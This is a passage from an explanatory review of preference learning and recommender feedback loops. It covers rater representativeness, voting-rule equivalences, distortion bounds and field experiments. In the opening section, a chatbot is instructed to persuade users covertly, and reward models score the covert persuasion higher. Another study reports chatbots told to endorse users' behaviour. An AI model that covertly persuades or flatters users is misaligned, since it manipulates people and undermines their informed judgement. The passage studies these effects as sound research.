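Users partly noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the control group. Velez and colleagues also replayed some of the users' opening messages and scored the answers with a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. Covertly persuasive answers scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Training on such scores might therefore discourage open political persuasion more than covert persuasion, although a reward model is only a rough substitute for asking users.

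### An effect on users is not evidence of an aim

A long-term training objective can reward a system for changing its users, but a change in users does not show that this reward caused it. X's feed could have changed people's opinions in at least three ways. The algorithm may have promoted posts that attracted engagement, many of which were conservative at the time. The company may have wanted to promote conservative posts. Or the system may have learned that people with certain opinions use X more, and selected posts that produced those opinions. Gauthier and colleagues randomised which feed people saw, not how X trained its algorithm, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

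Other evidence suggests that the algorithm changes attitudes because it promotes engaging posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, describes the change in attitudes as a possible "by-product of the attention economy". None of this rules out a deliberate choice by the company, and X can alter the algorithm without telling anyone.

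In the chatbot and re-ranking experiments, the researchers chose what the systems were meant to do. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade people, and it barely persuaded them. Cheng and colleagues told theirs to endorse people's behaviour. This also affected people's willingness to apologise, although the instructions did not call for that. A system can therefore have a harmful effect without being designed to produce it.

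Researchers would need to randomise the training objective to show that it had led a system to change its users. They could train two recommenders on the same data, reward only one for engagement that comes from changed tastes, and randomly assign users to them. If users' tastes moved further under the one with that reward, and in the direction that earned it more engagement, the objective would be the likely cause. None of the experiments described here did this.

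## Whose preferences the system learns

A preference-learning system can favour some people over others because they supply far more data, or because the method that combines everyone's data into a score settles disagreements in their favour. A more representative sample corrects the imbalance in the data but does not settle the disagreements. Even if every user of a video app supplied exactly one comparison, the app would still need a way to rank a video that half of them love and the other half hate.

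### Heavy users and people who never rate

In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) examined three public datasets often used to test recommenders: location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. In each, the more active half of users supplied 75 to 80 percent of the data.

The example paper could make such an imbalance much worse because it compares videos in pairs. A user who watched 10 videos supplies 45 possible pairs, and one who watched 100 supplies 4,950. The second user then counts 110 times as much after watching 10 times as many videos, unless the method caps the number of pairs per user or gives every user the same total weight.

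Heavy users' data can still help other people. Liu and colleagues trained a recommender on a fixed sample of users, then added different kinds of users to the training data and measured how well it served the original sample. In all three datasets, average accuracy improved most when they added very active users who liked unpopular items, although the gain was marginal in the dataset of business reviews. Discarding such users' data could therefore harm less active users who share their tastes.

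Heavy use is more troubling when the most active people also hold unusual views, as seems to be true of Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only if raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20 percent of the raters supplied about 80 percent of the ratings. The most active tenth were also more politically polarised than the rest, judging by whose posts they wanted to see corrected.

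The researchers then reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active raters. Of the 152,565 publicly visible notes, 4,587 (3 percent) no longer qualified. Some may have dropped out simply because they had fewer ratings, regardless of who gave them. Even so, ten people had a noticeable effect on a system designed to require broad agreement.

People who never rate anything have no influence on what a system learns from ratings, and they are not a random selection of users. In a survey reported in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), about 65 percent of music listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes a similar tendency in online reviews, which people typically write when they are extremely satisfied or dissatisfied.

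Suppose 100 of a song's 1,000 listeners love it and would rate it five out of five, while the other 900 feel neutral and would rate it three. Its true average is 3.2. If half of those who love it leave a rating but only one in twenty of the others does, the service receives 50 fives and 45 threes, for an average of about 4.1. The error would be the same with ten times as many listeners. Watch time on a video app partly avoids this problem because the app records it for everyone, but people who dislike what the app shows them and leave are soon missing from the data.

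### Recommenders that work better for some groups

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tested whether recommenders are equally accurate for users of different ages and genders. They found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in two datasets. These differences sometimes but not always followed group size, so authors cannot assume that the largest group gets the best recommendations.

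*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated and extended this work. Accuracy fell as users got older and was lower for women than for men. Usage also strongly predicted accuracy, which may partly explain these gaps, because a model has less to learn from people who use the service less. If light use explains much of a gap between men and women, adding more women to the dataset may help less than improving predictions for light users.

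Both studies used offline evaluation, so lower accuracy for a group suggests that the group may be getting worse recommendations but does not measure how satisfied anyone was.

### Hired raters

Chatbot developers often pay people to judge answers, which gives the developers more control over who takes part. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

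The researchers used these ratings to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew a group of participants, found the model that the group rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would suit other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited others badly. In the US data, groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well.

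Groups of 100 white Americans made choices that suited the population as a whole better than those of representative groups of 100 Americans, but suited non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one was people's favourite only 45 percent of the time when they compared it with up to three others.

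This experiment involved choosing between finished models, so it does not show how much a model would change if different people had trained it. The participants were also more white, Western and educated than the world's population, and all spoke English.

People also disagree about newer models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A developer could therefore balance its raters by ethnicity and politics and still get a misleading ranking by hiring mostly young people. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy.

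### Whose opinions language models reflect

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose it. They then scored the similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

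After training on human feedback, the groups that models matched best shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.774 for liberals. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, so it matched both groups less well, with a larger drop for very conservative people. All the models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

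These models are now several years old, and the comparison cannot show that the raters caused the shift, because developers also write the raters' instructions and choose the other training data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked more directly at what feedback teaches by testing seven open reward models on questions from the same polls. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, almost the opposite of the earlier result. The seven models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

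The two results may differ partly because of how Elle converted reward scores into opinions. If a model gives every answer a similar score, the conversion makes the model look evenly divided, so it will seem closest to groups that are also divided. Whatever the reason, authors cannot assume that feedback always favours the same people, so they need to test their own model.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

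Suppose 60 percent of users mildly prefer video A to video B and would gain 1 unit of value from seeing A instead. The other 40 percent strongly prefer B and would lose 5. The average value of A relative to B is:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$$

If everyone picks the video they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data scores A about 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same whether the minority stood to lose 50 units or half a unit, because a comparison records which video someone chose but not how much they cared.

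Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more realistic example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

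A representative sample would not necessarily prevent this. If most of the country's students had no use for the grant, a representative set of comparisons would still teach the chatbot to leave it out.

### A third option that decides the winner

Suppose 51 percent of users rank three videos A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each video wins if every pair is equally common in the data.

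| Video | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority prefers video A to both B and C, yet a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. With A's score set at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.71 and C about −0.80, so the model predicts that people will choose B over A 67 percent of the time, when only 49 percent do. One score per video cannot reproduce all three results, and B's score is higher because everyone prefers B to C.

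This is an instance of a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average share of wins. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them. Researchers who fit such a model to many people's choices are therefore combining those choices by Borda count, even if they don't realise it.

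B is a reasonable winner here because nobody ranks it last, while 49 percent of users rank A last. But whether B wins depends on which other comparisons are in the data. A would win if C were left out, or if the data contained more than about 25 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. In a recommender's log, the existing ranking largely determines which videos people see, so it also influences whose favourite wins.

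The Borda count can also reward people for lying. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49 percent and C's would rise to 50, so A would come first with 51. Most people watching videos have no reason to do this, but an organised group of raters might.

### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly a system can serve its users when it learns only from comparisons. Standard chatbot training fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single "mythical" user. Distortion measures the cost to the real ones:

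$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of } \frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value the method achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the analysis, each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

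$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. The earlier 60/40 split helps explain why. If those users chose with β equal to 1, the majority would pick A only 73 percent of the time because their preference is weak, while the minority would almost never pick it. A would win 44 percent of comparisons, and the pooled data would correctly favour B. If everyone always chose the option they preferred, A would win 60 percent of comparisons, because the choices would no longer show how weak the majority's preference is.

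When β is large, the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has at least about twice the minimum distortion. Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. With this limit, the method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can have no upper bound if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, keeps distortion at the minimum with or without this limit.

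These are worst cases. They prove that some population of users would fare this badly, but not that any real population does.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model estimates an average score μ and a spread σ for each option. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

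$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that people disagree about an option, or judge it by different standards.

The researchers tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The method detected the conflict between the two criteria. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

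The researchers then looked at prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time. Another version of the new method estimates the probability of each of several possible scores for an answer. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores, this version preferred the harmful answer 13.4 percent of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The improvement came entirely from using the low end, because with average scores the same version preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time.

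Marking down answers that people disagree about makes more sense for avoiding harmful answers than for recommending videos, because a recommender that did this would bury videos that a minority loves. The method also cannot identify which people disagree, or recover the size of the loss in the 60/40 case. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out the average value of each option from comparisons alone.

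### Separate answers for separate groups

If a service knows which group someone belongs to, it can learn what that group prefers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and learned from these comparisons which coffees to serve. They then used ratings from people outside the training data to check how well those choices suited six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

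Nash learning that treated everyone alike raised the average rating but left several groups worse off than serving coffees at random would have. For the worst-served group, distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.28 with this method, 1.12 with random coffees, and 1.08 when the system took groups into account. The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so the gap might be smaller for other groups.

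According to Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons this approach needs is inversely proportional to a group's share of users, so a group that makes up 5 percent of users requires roughly 20 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would require even more, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Their method avoids this by learning one system for all the groups together, but the service still has to know everyone's characteristics.

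*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows how splitting preference data by group can leave too little of it. The paper splits a large set of chatbot comparisons by ethnic group, with 14,266 votes from the largest group and 1,392 from the smallest. To have enough connected comparisons within each group, it covers only 15 of the 33 chatbots.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A service could instead choose whatever is best for the group that fares worst. In the 60/40 case, showing A leaves the minority 5 units worse off than showing B would, while showing B leaves the majority only 1 unit worse off, so the service would show B under this rule.

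The rule can also deny most users a large benefit to spare a few a small loss. If 99 percent of users would gain 5 units from A and 1 percent would lose 1, A is better by an average of 4.94 units per user. But if the service measures gains and losses relative to B, the rule picks B, because the small group's loss of 1 is the worst outcome. The result also depends on how the groups are drawn, because a badly served minority spread across all of them would go unnoticed.

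Brodkey and colleagues note that some existing methods try to protect the worst-off group by minimising the largest training error for any group. Training error is easier to measure than value to users, but the group with the largest error may not be the worst off. A group whose members answer inconsistently will produce large errors however well the system serves them.

### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

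Fitting a Bradley-Terry model already amounts to using a voting rule, so developers could choose a rule they are willing to defend. Nash learning is based on a rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the option, or random mix of options, that no other choice would beat in a head-to-head vote. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the rule always picks that option, so it would choose A in the three-video case.

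Majority rule would also choose A in the 60/40 case, at least if everyone reliably picked what they preferred. It is no better than the Borda count at detecting how strongly people feel. When no option beats all the others, the rule may give different users different answers at random, which could be acceptable for songs but not for medical advice.

### The case for simple averaging

A single score that counts everyone's comparisons equally works better than the two invented cases might suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks options by their average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option and are unrelated from one option to the next. Songs in a similar style may roughly meet these conditions, with each one pleasing some listeners and boring others. The conditions aren't met when one option is much more divisive than the rest, as A was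 in the 60/40 case.

Giving more weight to strong feelings is not always fairer either. Suppose the 40 percent objected to video A because it showed a same-sex couple. Few people would want the app to hide the video just because those objections were strong. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a system known to reward strong feelings would also encourage people to exaggerate them.

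Pooling also takes few resources and requires no personal information. People with unusual tastes benefit from the data of everyone who shares some of those tastes. For a ranking of ordinary videos, these advantages may outweigh the risk. They are a weaker reason to pool preferences for a chatbot that advises students about money, where a mistake can cost a few people a lot.

Developers who want a true average of people's preferences can ask for ratings instead of comparisons. In the 60/40 case, averaging ratings would correctly favour B if people reported their gains and losses accurately. But one person may give a four out of five where another with the same preference gives a three, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their rating scale was harder to use and made it harder to compare one person with another.

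### What personalisation leaves unsolved

If each user gets their own ranking, the service can show A to the 60 percent and B to the 40 percent. This removes much of the conflict, but only for users the service has a lot of data on. For someone who has watched five videos, a recommender has to rely mostly on what other people watched, so heavy users still have a lot of influence. The recommenders that worked less well for women and older people were already personalized.

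Chatbots are harder to personalise because few datasets link judgements to detailed information about the people who made them, as *PRISM-X* (2026) points out. Telling a model which group to imitate is a poor substitute for such data. Santurkar and colleagues found that this brought models only slightly closer to the group's opinions, and Elle found no evidence that it corrected reward models' biases.

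Some choices also have to be the same for everyone. X either shows a Community Note to the public or does not. A video app may tailor its predictions to each user but use the same formula to weigh likes against watch time. Companies tend to release whichever version does better on average in a field experiment. If they measure total watch time, someone who watches three hours a day counts 18 times as much as someone who watches ten minutes.

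Santurkar and colleagues warn that personalising models to a group's views could increase polarisation. Even a system that gave each person exactly what they wanted would not account for its effects on other people.

### What a paper can report

A paper should describe the people behind its data as well as the number of records. Twelve million viewing records could come from 7,000 people or from a million. Authors who use a log of user activity can usually report the number of users, the country and dates, how the dataset's creators selected users, and what share of the data came from the most active 10% of users. Authors who hire raters can also report how they recruited the raters, along with the raters' age, gender, education and language.

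*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports the demographics of its chatbot raters by country. In India, 69 percent of them were men. The paper also includes a more balanced subset, in which 54 percent were men, so other researchers can check whether the imbalance affects their results.

The next step is to report results by group. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divides the users of a film-rating dataset by gender, age and occupation, and those of a music dataset by gender, age and country. The film test set contains only 620 users, so some groups are probably small. Authors should therefore report the number of people in each group and a margin of error that reflects that number, because a thousand pairs from ten users are much weaker evidence than a thousand pairs from a thousand users.

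The example paper's log contains no ages or genders, and its authors should not guess them from what people watch. They can still divide users by how much they watch or how common their tastes are. Suppose the more active half supplies 75 percent of the test pairs, and the new model orders 73 percent of their pairs correctly but only 65 percent of the less active half's. The overall figure is still 71 percent:

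$$0.75 \times 73 + 0.25 \times 65 = 71$$

Counting both halves of the app's users equally would give an accuracy of 69 percent. If the best earlier method scored 66 percent for the less active half, the new model would be worse for those users, even though its overall accuracy was three percentage points higher.

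## How a recommender's output becomes its own training data

A recommender can create imbalances in its training data even if every user and video starts out equally represented. The log covers only what the recommender showed, so the next model may repeat an early mistake and never get the data that would correct it.

### Two equally good videos

Suppose a service shows two new videos, A and B, 100 times each. Each video has a 10 percent chance of being clicked each time it is shown, but A happens to get 12 clicks and B gets 8. A gap of at least four clicks would occur by chance in about 40 percent of such trials.

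From then on, the service shows only the video with the higher estimated click rate. The table shows what happens if A's luck is average after the first trial.

| Stage | A's clicks / showings | A's estimate | B's clicks / showings | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the trial | 12 / 100 | 12% | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| After 900 more showings | 102 / 1,000 | 10.2% | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| After 9,900 more showings | 1,002 / 10,000 | 10.02% | 8 / 100 | 8% |

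The estimate for A was too high, but the service keeps showing A, so new data brings the estimate down to near the true rate of 10 percent. That is still above the 8 percent estimated for B, so the service doesn't show B again and collects no data to correct that estimate, which is too low. B would return only if A had an exceptionally bad early run.

Viewers lose nothing here, since the videos are equally good, but whoever made B loses an audience. If B were the better video, with a true rate of 12 percent, it would still have a 14 percent chance of getting eight clicks or fewer in its first 100 showings. The service would then usually drop it, and viewers would lose too. The risk is greatest for videos with very few showings. A video with a true rate of 10 percent has a 12 percent chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings.

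The gap grows faster if the service ranks videos by total clicks. After the 900 extra showings, A has 102 clicks and B has 8, so A looks nearly 13 times as popular. This is one source of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour popular items more than people's tastes justify. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) presents a model of a similar loop for news. In the model, clicks and likes raise an item's rank, and people click more on higher-ranked items. People with extreme views are quicker to like and share, so giving likes more weight increases engagement but pushes extreme items up the ranking.

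### How exploration corrects the error

A service explores when it shows items that it currently ranks lower, to learn more about them. The simplest method is to pick items at random some of the time. Suppose B's true rate is 12 percent and the service gives it 5 percent of the next 10,000 showings. B gets about 60 clicks in those 500 showings, which raises its estimate to 68 / 600, or 11.3 percent. A's estimate is 10.0 percent by then, so the service switches to B.

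Exploration loses clicks when the first estimate was right. If B's true rate were 6 percent, the 500 showings would produce 30 clicks instead of the 50 expected from A, a loss of about 2 percent of all clicks.

Random exploration also spends showings on videos that the service already has plenty of data on. Upper-confidence-bound methods avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. One version scores each video as

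$$\text{score} = \hat{c} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+t\ln^2 t)}{n}}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the video's estimated click rate, $n$ is how often the service has shown it, and $t$ is the total number of showings. After 1,000 showings of A and 100 of B, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.55, so the service shows B next. Thompson sampling, another common method, randomly draws a plausible click rate for each video, given its record, and shows the video with the higher draw. At the same point, B would win about 29 percent of the draws.

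### Early simulations of the loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop for 100 users whose individual tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item, based on its position in the list and an imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it. The simulation compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one based on everyone's true tastes. They either trained each recommender once or retrained it in every round.

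They paired each user with the person the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people who have each chosen ten items, five of them the same, score 5 / 15, or 0.33. When the recommender was trained only once, pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, pairs kept growing more alike without getting any more value from their choices. Retraining alone caused this, since users' tastes were fixed. Users who got less value had generally converged more with their partner.

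A Princeton group rebuilt the simulation from its published description. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) reports broadly similar results from 400 trials of each recommender, compared with ten in the original. But *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the group had first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds of lines of code. On that measure, two of the recommenders made people less alike than the ideal one did. This is likely because a recommender gives similar lists to people it groups together, but may put people with truly similar tastes in different groups. Winecoff and colleagues consider both measures reasonable, so "recommenders make people more alike" is too broad a summary of the original finding.

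*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interests change in response to recommendations. For many items in the simulation, clicking an item made the user more interested in it and ignoring it made them less interested. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item becomes extreme if the recommender keeps showing it forever. The recommender can only speed this up or slow it down. In the simulation, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed its choices to the five items that clicks reinforced most. One with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests did so faster than the two that explored.

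Exploration is less of a safeguard in this model than in the two-video case. It can even speed up the narrowing, because it helps the recommender find the items that reinforce themselves most. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so the service can limit how often it shows each one.

### More even shopping, more concentrated sales

Later simulations start from real records and let people ignore the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of further shopping. The simulation kept the customers' real shopping days and numbers of purchases but chose what they bought, from product categories such as vitamins.

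A customer picked from the recommender's 20 suggestions with a set probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer picked from a mix of popular items (40 percent), items they had bought before (40 percent) and unfamiliar ones (20 percent). The recommender retrained every month on the new purchases.

The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. They calculated it for each customer, across the items that person had bought, and for the whole shop. When customers always followed the recommender, each person's purchases were more evenly spread than when they never followed it, with the average individual Gini 11 to 35 percent lower, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, sales across the shop were more concentrated, with collective diversity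 down by as much as 28 percent.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Ten shoppers, each with a different favourite item, make ten purchases each. At first, each shopper buys their favourite nine times and coffee once. Recommendations then lead each shopper to buy their favourite five times and coffee five times.

| | Individual Gini | Collective Gini | Coffee's share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
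| Before | 0.40 | 0.01 | 10% |
| After | 0 | 0.41 | 50% |

Every shopper's measured diversity rises, although none of them has tried anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues likewise found that the rise in individual diversity came mainly from repeat purchases of a few popular items.

The results depended heavily on the recommender. LightGCN more than doubled the similarity between customers at full adoption, and almost all of its sales went to the 20 most popular items. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the comparison, made customers less alike and left collective diversity about the same as without recommendations, so an accurate recommender does not necessarily increase concentration.

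In a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added records from the music service Last.fm and followed the simulated users month by month. At any given time, users still spread their purchases or listening more evenly when the adoption rate was higher. But at every adoption rate, each user's spread became less even as the months passed. The researchers call the earlier gains in individual diversity "illusory" because those gains came from comparing different adoption rates at the end of the simulation.

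Individual diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, when users ignored the recommender completely. The simulated users relied heavily on past purchases and popularity when choosing, which may explain much of this. The decline over time is therefore weak evidence that recommenders narrow what people consume.

The evidence on concentration is stronger, because it comes from comparing users who followed recommendations with users who did not. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the collective Gini from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. As its adoption rose from 20 to 80 percent, coffee sales rose by 36 percent and sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 percent. Concentration changed much less on Last.fm, so a result from one kind of service may not apply to another.

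### What a simulation can establish

Winecoff and colleagues describe two kinds of simulation. In the 1950s, US Army engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the real bay and used it to judge a proposed dam. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, did not represent any particular city. It showed that one simple preference among residents was enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

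Chaney's and Jiang's simulations are closer to Schelling's. Under stated conditions, Chaney's show that retraining can make people more alike, and Jiang's show that self-reinforcing interests can become extreme. Neither can show how often this happens on a real service or how large the effect is. Barlacchi's simulations use real records, but they assume rules for what people choose, and those rules leave out prices, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty.

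Simulations also disagree because researchers measure different things under the same name. Winecoff and colleagues compared four studies of "filter bubbles", in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Some measured whether each person's choices narrowed over time, while others measured whether different people's choices converged. In one of the four, recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike.

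Simulations are still useful for comparing designs and finding faults before a launch. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) makes this case but warns that good performance in simulation does not justify claims about the real world. Results are more convincing if they hold when researchers repeat the simulation with different rules for users' choices, different retraining schedules, and a comparison group that ignores the recommender, because they then depend less on any one assumption.

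### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to help people sleep by asking 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. The campaign, which the app ran as a randomised experiment from 29 April to 6 May, may have set off a feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

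The app assigned 10 percent of its users to the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its ranking algorithm added a small bonus to the scores of sleep reminders for these users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. Once a user had received a reminder, the bonus ended. Since the average user gets about 400 videos a day, the campaign changed very little of the feed directly.

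Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 users from the control group. About 18 percent of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. During the campaign, the treated users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app at night and 2.18 percent more overall.

These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. The researchers estimate that night use rose by 93 percent among people who received one because of the campaign. That percentage is relative to the average user's night use, and about a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the experiment, so the increase was probably smaller relative to the recipients' own usual night use.

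The effect outlasted the campaign. The table uses weekly totals, which give slightly lower figures for the campaign itself.

| Period | Change in night use | Change in total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No significant change |

The lasting increase at night is clear, but the increase in total use after the campaign is less certain because its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero in three of the first six weeks.

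### Did the recommender learn from the campaign?

Luo and colleagues suggest that the app had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn how much they liked it, much as the service in the two-video case never learned B's true rate. The campaign forced the recommender to explore. Users responded to the celebrities' videos, the recommender updated its estimate of their interests, and it kept showing them related content after the bonus ended.

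The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of treated users' recommendations, and books a smaller share, during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. Across 38 categories, the gains tended to be larger for those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the app, that time might have increased too.

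Other results fit less well. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 percent of recommendations during the campaign, a smaller proportional gain than for games. The researchers also expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are small and could be due to chance.

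People may also have stayed up later for some other reason and received a different mix of videos as a result, because the app takes the time of day into account when it ranks them. Luo and colleagues could not observe the recommender's internal estimates and acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a general increase in attachment to the app. For a more direct test, the app could show the reminders to two random groups and keep one group's responses out of the training data. If the recommender had learned from the campaign, the extra viewing should last longer in the group whose responses were included.

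### Correction or harm?

Luo and colleagues describe the change as a correction that improved the match between videos and users. If they are right, the recommender had underestimated how much some people would watch and corrected its prediction. A better estimate is enough in the two-video case, but the campaign here was supposed to reduce late-night viewing and increased it instead.

As in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model, people may watch longer without benefiting more. Luo and colleagues did not ask participants how they slept or whether they were glad of the extra videos, and they leave the effect on users' welfare open. But viewing increased most at hours when most people need sleep, so a platform that calls the increase an improvement should have evidence that users welcomed it.

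The reminder may have worked for a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the experiment, the treated group spent about 2 percent less time on it at night than the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

This experiment also suggests that if a paper proposes reminders or warning labels to reduce overuse, a service that adopts them would need to check their effect after the recommender has retrained on people's responses.

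### What a fixed log leaves out

A fixed log cannot reproduce a feedback loop, and testing a model on such a log can hide the loop's damage. In the two-video case, the latest log contains only A, and the model's estimate for A is almost exactly right, so the model would score well on that log.

Tests on logged user data favour models that resemble the recommender in use when the data was collected, as Chaney and colleagues point out. MovieLens, a research website whose film ratings many researchers use as test data, recommends films by finding patterns across users' ratings. New models that work the same way will probably score better on its data than they should.

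Researchers can correct part of this bias if they know how likely the old system was to show each item. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting, which *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) writes for recommenders as

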